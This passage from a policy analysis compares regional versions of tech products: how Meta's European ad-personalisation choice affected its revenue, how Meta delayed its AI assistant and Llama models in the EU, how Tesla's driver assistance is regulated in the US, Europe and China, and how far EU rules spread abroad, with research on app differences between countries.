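| Q2 2026 | $14.1 billion | 24% | 31% | 19% |

European revenue grew by 29%, so the damage that Meta said might begin in the third quarter of 2025 is not visible. This doesn't prove that Meta exaggerated, because it was describing what might happen if the Commission imposed further changes, and those changes did not reach users until 2026.

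The second quarter of 2026 was the first full quarter after the date when Meta planned to stop letting users close the screens. Revenue had grown faster in Europe than in the US and Canada in each of the previous four quarters, but this time European growth was more than seven percentage points lower. European revenue still rose by $2.7 billion over the year.

### How much of the slowdown came from the new choice?

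Comparing revenue before and after the change can't isolate its effect, because other things changed at the same time. Exchange rates are probably the most important. Meta reports in dollars, and the euro averaged about $1.05 in the first quarter of 2025 but $1.13 in the second. Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was therefore measured against a quarter in which the weak euro had reduced European revenue in dollars. If the euro's value and the underlying growth had stayed the same through the first half of 2026, European growth in dollars would still have fallen from 40% in the first quarter to about 30% in the second.

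It actually fell to 24%. The remaining six points are worth about $650 million, or 4% of what Europe would otherwise have brought in that quarter. This rough calculation treats all European revenue as if it were in euros, and the effect of the new choice may be larger or smaller than the gap.

Growth in Asia-Pacific also fell by about 11 points between the two quarters, although users there had no such choice. MBI Deep Dives attributes "a good chunk" of the European slowdown to exchange rates, but suspects that less personalised adverts also held down prices.

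Improvements in Meta's technology could have hidden a larger loss of European revenue from the new choice. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li attributed a 12% rise in the average price of an advert worldwide to better advert performance, a stronger economy and currency movements. If better AI made every advert more valuable, European revenue could keep growing even if the new choice made it lower than it would otherwise have been.

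Meta's "Europe" also includes countries outside the EU, such as Britain, where the DMA doesn't apply. An effect within the EU would therefore look smaller in the regional total. And Meta can only estimate where its users are.

Later quarters will be harder to interpret. Meta has told advertisers it will add 2% to 5% to the cost of reaching people in several European countries, to recover taxes on digital services. Brussels Signal's *Meta hikes fees for advertisers in response to Europe's digital taxes* (2026) gives 1 July as the starting date, though there are some reports of an earlier start in certain markets. These fees could raise Meta's reported revenue or lead advertisers to spend less.

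Meta (2026) reported that worldwide revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter, compared with 28% in the second. Meta had given analysts other reasons to expect slower growth, including a comparison with a strong quarter the year before.

Meta could settle much of this itself. If it introduced the screens gradually, it could compare users who had already seen them with similar users in the same country who hadn't. Exchange rates and better technology would affect both groups equally.

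### What a less personalised default might cost

Controlled experiments on Meta's own platforms give some idea of how less personalised advertising affects revenue. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler found that losing data from other companies' websites and apps raised the typical cost of winning a customer by about a third. An advertiser who will pay only a fixed amount per customer would then value each advert about 25% less.

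In 2019 Google ran a harsher test. It selected users at random and disabled the cookies that track them between websites. Large publishers' revenue from those users fell by 52% on average.

Suppose that an advert loses between 25% and 52% of its value when it is less personalised. The total loss then depends on how many people get such adverts:

*Share of revenue lost = share of advertising revenue from people with less personalised adverts × loss of value per advert*

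If users who bring in 10% of the revenue choose the option, Meta loses between 2.5% and about 5% of the total. The 4% gap in the second quarter of 2026 would fit an uptake of roughly 8% to 16%, if the new choice caused the whole gap. If less personalised adverts were the default and nobody changed it, Meta would lose between 25% and 52%, or $3.5 billion to $7.3 billion every three months at second-quarter rates.

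These limits are approximate. Less personalised adverts on Facebook use less data than the adverts in the Meta experiments, which would make the loss larger. But Meta still knows a person's age and what they are looking at, whereas many of the publishers in Google's test knew little about their visitors. Advertisers in that test could also move their money to people who still had cookies. If every European had less personalised adverts, advertisers would have fewer places to move their money, so prices might fall less.

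Apple's iPhones offer a larger-scale comparison. In 2021 Apple began making apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, so iPhone users had to make a choice much like the one Europeans now face. Meta's finance chief at the time estimated that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of its revenue, though Meta had an interest in blaming Apple for a bad year.

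Offering a free, less personalised option is commercially feasible for Meta, which has stayed in Europe and continued to grow there. Making that option the default would probably cost more, because most of the cost depends on how many people get less personalised adverts, and a default is likely to affect far more people than a choice does.

The figures also suggest why Meta hasn't offered Americans the same choice. A 4% loss in the US and Canada would cost about $1 billion a quarter, surely much more than keeping a separate set of screens for Europe.

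### The late arrival of Meta AI

With advertising, Meta changed an existing product and stayed in the market. It treated new AI products differently.

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. In June 2024 it postponed the European launch after the Irish regulator asked it to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that without those posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant.

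The assistant launched in the EU on 20 March 2025, about a year and a half after its US launch. Meta blamed the delay on Europe's complex regulation. At first the assistant offered only text chat, without the image features available elsewhere. Meta also said it had not trained the underlying model on data from its EU users. It could therefore have launched without that data, although it may have been right that this would make the assistant worse.

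Meta began training AI on the public posts of European adults in late May 2025, after the Irish regulator reviewed its safeguards and a German court refused to block the training. Users can object to the use of their posts.

Britain got Meta's AI assistant in October 2024, five months before the EU, although their privacy laws are similar. The difference in timing may have come from how the regulators acted rather than from the text of the law, since Britain's regulator had let Meta resume its training plans in September.

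### The licence that excluded Europeans

Meta also withheld models that developers could otherwise download. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable.

| Model family | Release | What developers based in the EU could use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | The text models, but not the two that handle images |
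| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Neither of the released models, since both handle images |

The licence terms for both families exclude individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but they make an exception for people who only use a product built on the models. A company in Boston could therefore sell customers in Paris an image-reading assistant built on Llama 4 that the licence would bar a Paris company from building.

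This exclusion did not make Europeans any safer. They could still encounter the models' mistakes through other companies' products, and they got no extra safeguards. The exclusion was also hard to enforce, as is any licence for open weights.

Licences matter less for Meta's newer models. Meta offers Muse Spark 1.1 to developers through its servers, where it can refuse access by country. In October 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026)). That figure is not evidence that European law kept Muse out, since a company may start in its home market for many reasons.

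### Too costly to launch, or a way to press for weaker rules?

A company will keep a product out of a market if it expects regulatory compliance and possible fines to cost more than the product would earn there. It can also withhold the product, or exaggerate its reasons for doing so, because it hopes the absence will persuade governments to weaken their rules.

The delay to Meta AI fits the cost explanation fairly well. A regulator had intervened, and Meta had just paid large fines over its use of personal data. The launch also came three months after the European Data Protection Board published an opinion on how privacy law applies to AI models, which probably reduced legal uncertainty.

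The Llama exclusion is harder to explain this way. Mistral released an open model that could read images in September 2024, the same month Meta released Llama 3.2, and Google released one in March 2025. Neither company excluded European developers. Meta may have faced a greater legal risk because it uses public posts and photos from its own social networks to train AI. But it kept the exclusion for Llama 4 even after the Board's opinion and the launch of its assistant in the EU.

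Meta also used the threat of withholding AI models from Europe in its lobbying. Days before it released Llama 3.2, it organised an open letter from dozens of companies and researchers, warning that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models unless its rules became clearer and more consistent. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The refusal suggests that Meta wanted weaker rules as well as clearer ones, since a company that wanted only clearer rules might have signed.

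A rule may have affected a launch even if the company also lobbied against it. Concern about the rule and the wish to change it can also reinforce each other, because a company that already has doubts about launching loses little by using the product's absence to argue against the rule.

Withholding Llama cost Meta little, because developers could download the models for free. Withdrawing Facebook and Instagram from Europe would now cost it about $14 billion in advertising revenue every quarter. Meta wrote in its February 2022 annual report that it might have to stop offering the two services in Europe if it could not transfer data to the United States, but it never withdrew them. A company's absence from a market is therefore better evidence of a rule's cost when the company gives up a lot of revenue by staying out.

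Internal documents from before each decision would best separate the two explanations. If Meta forecast that fines and compliance would cost more than it expected to gain, regulation probably did make the product too expensive to launch. If the documents described a European launch as worthwhile but recommended waiting until after negotiations with Brussels, Meta was using its absence to bargain.

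Without such documents, the timing of later launches offers some evidence. If Meta releases a withheld model after a court or regulator resolves a specific legal question, that supports the cost explanation. If the release instead follows a political concession on a rule that had little to do with the model, that suggests bargaining. It would also help to know whether Meta ever offered regulators a version with extra safeguards, and how they responded.

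## Tesla's driver assistance in the United States, Europe and China

Tesla offers different versions of its driver assistance software in the United States, Europe and China because a carmaker can't put new driver assistance on European roads until an authority has approved it. Meta, by contrast, chose which AI products to withhold from Europe. Regulators can count crashes and kilometres for driver assistance, while hardly anyone has measured the effects of screen-time limits or chatbot warnings. But those counts haven't yet shown whether the stricter versions of Tesla's software are safer.

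### What the software does and why the driver stays responsible

Autopilot, Tesla's older package, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route through a city, turning at junctions, changing lanes and responding to pedestrians and cyclists. Both are "Level 2" on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, which means the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and correct mistakes.

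Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the "primary means of risk management" for Tesla's system. Tesla's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres, so drivers may have to take over before the system asks them to. But people are tempted to look away when the software drives well most of the time, so carmakers use sensors to check drivers' hands or eyes.

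### Who has to approve the software

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards set no specific limits on Level 2 steering, so Tesla can send new software to its customers without asking permission. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards, and if it finds a safety defect, it can require a recall, which for software usually means another download.

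In the EU, a national authority must grant type approval for each kind of vehicle or component before it goes on the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, notes that Teslas in Europe also run different software versions and the American and European versions of FSD are "NOT comparable".

In 2025 China's industry ministry tightened the rules on sending new driving functions to cars already sold, and told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving". Tesla launched a limited version of FSD in China that February but quickly suspended it pending approval, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving at the regulators' request. During the suspension, customers who had paid roughly $8,000 for the package could use only its motorway functions.

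Tesla began sending the city-driving functions to Chinese customers on 4 December 2026. Rivals such as BYD already offered similar functions, so Chinese rules evidently didn't ban them outright. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) cautions that the release doesn't establish that Tesla has the broader approval that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he hoped to get this month.

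### Europe's limits on steering and lane changes

For years, UN Regulation 79, a steering rule that the EU applies, determined what Autopilot could do in Europe. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, the car had to show a warning within 15 seconds and add an audible one within 30. If they still didn't respond, the steering assistance had to switch off within 30 seconds of the audible warning.

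The driver also had to start each automatic lane change with the indicator. Under the version of the rule in force when Tesla adapted Autopilot to it, the car had to begin crossing the line three to five seconds later and finish within another five. If traffic prevented the car from starting in time, it had to cancel the lane change.

For lane keeping, the rule capped sideways acceleration at 3 metres per second squared, a little under a third of the acceleration due to gravity. The acceleration a bend requires is:

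*Sideways acceleration = speed² ÷ radius of the bend*

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 3.9 metres per second squared of lateral acceleration to follow a bend with a radius of 200 metres. Autopilot could not legally steer through that bend at that speed. The car would have to slow to about 88 km/h, or the driver would have to do some of the steering.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems". It relies less on fixed limits for each manoeuvre and more on monitoring the driver and testing whether the driver can control the car. At first the driver had to start or confirm every manoeuvre, but later amendments let the system start some manoeuvres on motorways. According to Traficom, authorities can approve hands-free systems for motorways, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel elsewhere.

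FSD goes further by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns too, so Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows new technology if the applicant shows it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system seemed to go beyond even what the next planned amendments to Regulation 171 would allow.

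### The Dutch approval

RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and an analysis of 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe.

Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately. Sensors check their eyes and hands, and if a driver keeps ignoring warnings, the system becomes unavailable for a time. RDW also requires Tesla to report safety data every month instead of every year.

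Other regulators were less satisfied, particularly about speed. Drivers could set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, that allowed 120 km/h, at which a car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy. Traficom acknowledged that the car wouldn't always drive at the higher speed, but noted that speeding is very common in Finland and would probably be common with this system too.

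Tesla has since cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%, a change RDW approved in early November (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The setting now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Drivers also have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h and get earlier warnings if they stop paying attention (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Tesla also dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe. Finland approved the system about a week after RDW approved the lower speed margin (Euronews, *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote*, 2026).

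By 2 December, twelve EU countries allowed the system, including the Netherlands. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) lists mostly smaller states, and Italy joined later. EU governments may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system for the whole bloc. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. France says it will vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). If governments reject the proposal, the national approvals will lapse after six months. Jakobi also cites a Commission letter indicating that Tesla must make further technical changes before EU-wide approval.

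| | US: Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Europe: Autopilot under Regulation 79 | Europe: Tesla Assisted Driving | China: Tesla Assisted Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Can be off the wheel if the driver appears attentive | On the wheel | Can be off up to 130 km/h, but ready to take over | Driver must supervise continuously |
| Eye monitoring | Yes, by a cabin camera | Not required by the rule | Yes, and required for approval | Unclear |
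| Who starts a lane change? | The system can | The driver, with the indicator | The system can | The system can, in certain situations |
| Limit on sharp steering | No specific federal limit | 3 metres per second squared | Regulators assess whether the driver can keep control | Unclear |
| Availability | Nationwide | EU-wide | Twelve EU countries | Selected newer cars, since 4 December 2026 |

The current European version is stricter than the American one about speed, but less strict than the old European Autopilot about keeping hands on the wheel. That may be a reasonable trade-off, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a camera is more likely to detect that. However, Traficom points out that a hands-free driver needs an extra step to take over. The driver has to find the wheel first, possibly while it is turning.

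### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there with Autopilot's steering function. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had spent more than two years investigating crashes, starting with collisions with parked emergency vehicles. It concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing the system.

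Tesla's remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from motorways, and suspended access for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The following month, Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars in China over the same problem.

When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard was visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to notice the hazard.

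NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and the agency's own tests of others had raised concerns. It also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A safeguard that people must switch on will tend to miss those who most need it, as with TikTok's optional tools.

The recall shows that Tesla could change driver monitoring in millions of cars without changing the hardware, but not that the change prevented crashes. Establishing that would require comparing crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on before and after the update, not just counting crashes afterward.

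### Do the reminders make drivers pay attention?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a study of Autopilot's attention warnings in 2024. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, and got 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver hadn't responded fell by 64%.

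The drivers had clearly learned what the car required. But they did other things more often while using Autopilot, particularly just after a warning, when they could expect some time before the next one. Reminders can therefore change behaviour without making people more attentive overall.

The study tested reminders based mainly on the steering wheel, so it doesn't establish how well the newer eye monitoring works. Drivers should find it harder to satisfy eye monitoring without looking at the road, but they can look ahead while thinking about something else.

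### Current American investigations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million Teslas because of reports that FSD ran red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

Another investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, has reached the last stage before NHTSA closes it or seeks a recall. It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. Kuai Keji's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents related to an internal Tesla file called "radar saves us". Tesla began removing forward radar from its cars in 2021, and the file may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of relying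 on cameras.

NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the impaired-camera alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its sound. Under self-certification, Tesla could weaken the warning for everyone and NHTSA could question the decision two years later, whereas in the Netherlands RDW assesses changes to the approved system before drivers get them.

Advance approval takes longer, and it can't catch every fault either. RDW's tests are extensive, but faults that occur once in several million kilometres may appear only after many people use the system, which is why the monthly reports matter.

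### Can stricter limits make the car drive worse?

In late 2025 Tesla wrote that changing FSD to comply with Europe's older rules would make it unsafe or unusable in many cases. The steering cap is a plausible example, though the danger depends on how Tesla writes the software to comply with it. If the car slows down before a sharp bend, the driver loses a few seconds. If it enters too fast and reaches the cap halfway round, the driver suddenly has to correct the steering.

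The time limit on lane changes has a similar problem. In heavy traffic, a gap may open after six seconds, when the car has already had to cancel the lane change. The driver then has to signal again, which may confuse other drivers. A longer limit could avoid this without letting the car change lanes on its own.

Tesla made a comparable case for the 50% speed margin. The system can misread a speed limit, so a driver may need a way to speed up a car that is going too slowly on a fast road. The company also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. According to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, Germany's transport ministry accepted a small part of this argument, that driving slightly over the limit can sometimes smooth traffic. But that supports a 10% margin much better than a 50% one. A driver can also correct for a misread limit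 by pressing the accelerator.

None of these arguments is backed by published crash data comparing Autopilot under the European limits with the same software without them. They are a good reason to test a limit before imposing it, but only weak evidence that fewer limits are safer.

### Is the stricter version safer?

Tesla's own statistics don't establish how safe FSD is. Musk and other executives have claimed that it is up to ten times safer than human drivers, but Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found several invalid comparisons behind such figures. Tesla counted only FSD crashes in which an airbag deployed and compared them with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones. It also compared its new cars with much older ones that lacked modern safety equipment (Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026)).

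Even with a consistent definition of a crash, comparing the American and European versions would still be difficult. People drive on different roads, and motorways have far fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets. Tesla owners may differ from other drivers in age and income. They also choose when to use the system, so they may switch it on for easy stretches and drive the hard parts themselves.

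Suppose, for illustration, that two versions are equally safe, each with one crash per million kilometres on motorways and four in towns. If people use the strict version on motorways for 90% of their distance, it will have 1.3 crashes per million kilometres overall. If they use the permissive version equally on both kinds of road, it will have 2.5. The strict version would look almost twice as safe, although it isn't safer on either kind of road.

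RDW made a better comparison than Tesla did. It compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but didn't have FSD. This removes the difference between new and old cars, but people driving test cars may be more careful than ordinary owners. RDW later described the result more cautiously. In its original explanation, it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after questions in the Dutch parliament in June, it wrote "at least as safe".

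RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD since the approval "without any relevant incidents", a term it didn't define. This is reassuring evidence against frequent serious faults, but almost no evidence about the risk of death. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, so ordinary driving over that distance would lead to about 0.12 deaths on average. If FSD were five times as deadly, the average would be 0.6, and the chance of no deaths would still be better than even.

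RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, considers the American and European versions of Tesla's driver assistance too different to compare. American results, including crash data, therefore don't establish that the European version is safe or that it has every fault found in the American one.

The changes Tesla made this autumn allow a better comparison, because the same owners, in the same cars and countries, had their speed margin cut from 50% to 10% and began getting earlier warnings. RDW could compare their driving before and after, allowing for winter weather. Tesla could also avoid the weather problem by giving the next such update to a random half of its cars a few weeks early. Deaths would be too rare to compare, but speeding, hard braking and ignored warnings are common enough that a difference could appear within weeks.

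## When a safer version spreads beyond the region that required it

Tesla's lower speed margin applies only in the European countries that approved its driver assistance, and Meta offers the choice of less personalised adverts only in Europe. But DeepSeek's political refusals reach users everywhere, and OpenAI launched its teenage version of ChatGPT worldwide. The Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, is the best-known explanation of why one region's rules sometimes change products elsewhere.

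### Bradford's five conditions

*Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) summarises the five conditions in Bradford's theory. The EU must be a large enough market that companies want to sell there. It must have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that complies in Europe is legal in most other places too. The target must be inelastic, which means a company can't escape the rule by moving. A firm can move its headquarters to avoid a tax, but it can't move Europe's consumers. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, which means making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is impractical or too expensive.

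If all five hold, companies apply EU rules elsewhere by choice, which is the de facto effect. Bradford also describes a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* attributes that copying to the EU's reputation as a regulator.

The European cases differ most in how easily the company can divide the product by region. For an advertising screen or a line of text under a chat box, a setting is enough. Four other conditions don't explain much of the difference. TikTok, Meta, X and OpenAI all want to stay in the EU, face stricter rules there than in most places, and can't move their European users. Enforcement varies somewhat, since the Commission has fined Meta over its advertising model but has yet to decide whether TikTok's addictive design breaks the law.

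### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that companies would choose to follow parts of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, outside the EU as well. The prediction was mainly about "high-risk" systems, estimated at 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some software for managing workers were among the most likely cases.

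Their main reason was that some rules affect a product early in its development. Suppose a company makes software that reads X-rays. If EU law requires it to document its training data and manage risks from the start, a version without those features would need its own development process. The European Commission estimated that the Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned estimated up to 17%. But the company pays much of that only once. After it builds the compliant version for Europe, selling the same version in Canada may be cheaper than maintaining a second one.

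They also argued that if compliance makes a product much worse or more expensive, customers outside the EU will prefer a version that doesn't comply, and the company may even leave the EU. They expected EU rules to have less effect elsewhere on credit scoring and government systems, because companies already tend to build those for one country.

The main prediction is still untested, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected most of the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act to have no strong de facto effect, because separate versions would be cheap and the restricted behaviour profitable. TikTok's European feed without profiling and Meta's advertising choice fit this prediction well.

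They were also largely right about China. They expected few Chinese rules to spread through foreign companies, which often already make separate products for China, but thought the rules might spread through Chinese exports. ByteDance limited its lockout to its separate Chinese app, while DeepSeek exported a model trained to follow Chinese content rules.

Their predictions about warnings were less accurate. They saw a modest chance that companies would also display AI labels outside the EU, because removing a label could look dishonest. But DeepSeek's longer warning about errors, which Italy required under consumer law, appears only for prompts in Italian. They also thought American rules were unlikely to spread, because the United States probably wouldn't legislate more strictly than the EU. Congress hasn't done so, but lawsuits and an informal White House request have since influenced what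 OpenAI offers worldwide.

### Doubts about the Brussels effect

Some critics accept that EU rules spread but question whether that is good. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected the AI Act to have a Brussels effect but worried that it borrows its method from product safety law, where regulators multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity. That method works for a toy that might choke a child, but less well for violations of fundamental rights, which can be hard to quantify or can build up from many small harms. Countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness too.

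A year later, Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, was more doubtful that the Act would spread widely. Some countries lack the expertise to apply it, and others want their own approach. Companies that might have lobbied for EU-style rules at home, to avoid a disadvantage against local rivals, may instead make a separate European product and lobby against them.

Kullas and colleagues, of the Centre for European Policy, surveyed 40 companies together with a business association from south-west Germany. Of the 40, 29 agreed at least partly that their products had to meet EU requirements when sold outside the EU. Twenty-eight considered this a disadvantage, mostly because of higher production costs, and three considered it an advantage.

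The survey is weak evidence about AI products. It is small, and its question covered companies that had to follow EU rules "de jure or de facto", so the results don't separate companies that chose to make one version from those that foreign law required to comply. Its more specific answers are still useful. 70% often or always met EU product safety rules abroad, but only about a third regularly applied EU rules on AI and cybersecurity when manufacturing there. Making a second version may require a second production line for physical goods, but usually not for software.

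More recently, the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined what 2,973 companies disclose about their use of AI. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, though the effect is not yet broad. The United States has the most of these non-EU companies, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

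The Act applies to many foreign companies, as The Brussels Times points out, so an American company that cites it may be describing its legal duties in Europe. Euronews describes nearly half of the companies that cite the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it, but the location of a company's headquarters doesn't establish that. A mention in a policy document also doesn't show that a company changed its product, let alone the version it sells in the United States. Detecting a de facto effect would require comparing the products.

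### How often apps differ between countries

Kumar and colleagues made such comparisons for Android apps. They downloaded each batch of apps in all 26 countries within a day, so that an ordinary update was unlikely to look like a regional difference. The files differed between countries for 596 of 5,684 apps, about one in ten. Of these, 127 requested different permissions, 118 had extra advertising trackers in some countries, and 23 allowed unencrypted connections only in some countries.

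A regional version could be more secure but less private. An app from the phone maker Honor encrypted its connections only in Britain and Germany, but it also requested the user's precise location only in those countries.

It was much more common for an app to be unavailable in at least one country, as 3,672 were. Developers had blocked 2,419 apps in one or more countries, while 61 were unavailable because of government requests. Many of the blocked apps were for shopping or food and had little reason to operate abroad. Even so, withholding a product appears to be a more common response to national differences than adapting it.

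Guo, Nong and colleagues, in *Code Speaks Louder*, used a stricter test on apps they collected in October 2024. They excluded 780 apps that differed only in third-party code the app never ran, which left about 5% of their sample with regional differences. The share was 3% to 6% for apps first released before 2020 and 7% to 15% for newer ones. The most common differences were in advertising and other ways of making money. In one location-tracking app, people in some countries saw a consent form and a link to the privacy policy, while people elsewhere saw only Android's standard permission request.

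In these data, only 1.2% of the apps differed between Germany and Pakistan, compared with 4.2% between the United States and Pakistan. Germany's share should be higher if strict privacy law were the main reason for separate versions. Developers may be applying European rules everywhere, or they may control the European differences from their servers, where this method can't detect them.

Alecci and colleagues criticised both earlier studies for counting differences that Google's store creates on purpose, such as language files. They compared only the base file, which is supposed to be identical everywhere, and still found differences in 33 of 382 apps (8.6%).

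The GeoTwins dataset of separately published national apps has 81,963 entries, but these come from only 859 families of apps. Each entry is a pair, so American Express's nine national apps produce 36 of them. The researchers sampled 383 pairs, at most one from each family. More than 80% of the pairs had identical permissions, and more than 80% had identical third-party code libraries. Many companies that publish a separate app for each country evidently change very little between versions.

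All three studies examined files on the phone, so they would miss a time limit that TikTok switched on from its servers, an Italian warning on a website, and the location check in Grok. Kumar and colleagues left out China because Google's store doesn't operate there. The GeoTwins method only pairs apps that have similar names containing a country or its code, so it wouldn't pair Douyin with TikTok. The share of apps that behave differently by country is therefore probably higher than 5% to 10%.

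These studies also can't show how many protections began in one country and then went global, which is the number needed to test the Brussels effect. An app that follows European rules everywhere looks the same in their data as one that no regulator has affected.

### Protections for children that went worldwide

In 2022 Fairplay, an American campaign group, found that Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp gave young people stronger protections in some countries than in others. WhatsApp, for example, had a minimum age of 16 in the EU and Britain but 13 in most other places. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in most countries and for under-18s in a few.

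Both differences have since narrowed, Instagram's toward the safer version and WhatsApp's toward the weaker one. In September 2024 Meta announced that new Instagram users under 18 would start with private accounts, first in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and then in the rest of the world. Earlier that year WhatsApp had lowered its European minimum age to 13, which shows that a company that wants a single version can choose the weaker one if the law allows it.

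Steve Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap since 2017 in a 2024 report for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre run by the London School of Economics and 5Rights. The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes. Britain's children's code took full effect that September, requiring online services to give children high privacy settings by default.

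Some of that year's changes applied worldwide. TikTok made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default, and Google announced that it would stop targeting adverts at under-18s based on their age, gender or interests. If the British code caused these changes, a country with a much smaller market than the EU influenced products everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with Bradford's first condition.

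The timing suggests that the code prompted the changes, but American politicians were also pressing the companies in 2021, particularly after a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on teenagers. Wood is a former deputy head of the regulator that wrote the code, so he had a professional interest in its success. Counting the changes also gives an optional tool for parents the same weight as a setting that protects every child automatically.

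### The cases side by side

The table lists the main regional protections and restrictions at the seven companies, and some that began in one country and spread beyond it. It also includes a few options and refusals that aren't safer defaults but help explain which measures spread.

| Default or change | Who required it | How the company delivered it | Did it spread? | Known cost | Known effect |
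|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin: 40-minute lock for under-14s | ByteDance, under pressure from Chinese regulators | Separate app with real-name registration | No | Unknown | Not measured |
| TikTok: feed without profiling | EU law | Optional setting | Not at launch | Unknown | Not measured |
| TikTok: no personalised adverts for ages 13 to 17 | EU law | Setting by region and age | Not when announced | Some advertising revenue | Not measured |
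| TikTok Lite: no rewards for watching | European Commission, through commitments | Withdrawn feature | No | Unknown | Ended the rewards in France and Spain |
| DeepSeek: clearer warning about errors | Italian regulator, through commitments | Web page text, by language of prompt | No | Probably very small | Not measured |
| DeepSeek: political refusals | Chinese law | Training and filters | Yes | Unknown | Withholds information from users |
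| Grok: no editing real people into revealing clothes | Several governments, amid public outrage | Filter | Yes | Unknown | Tests found gaps |
| Grok: no generating such images | National laws | Geoblock | No | Unknown | Not measured |
| Google's Veo 3: no children in videos made from text | Google's own decision | Setting for developers | No | Unknown | Not measured |
| ChatGPT: switch for history and training | Italian order, probably among other reasons | Optional setting | Yes | Probably small | Not measured |
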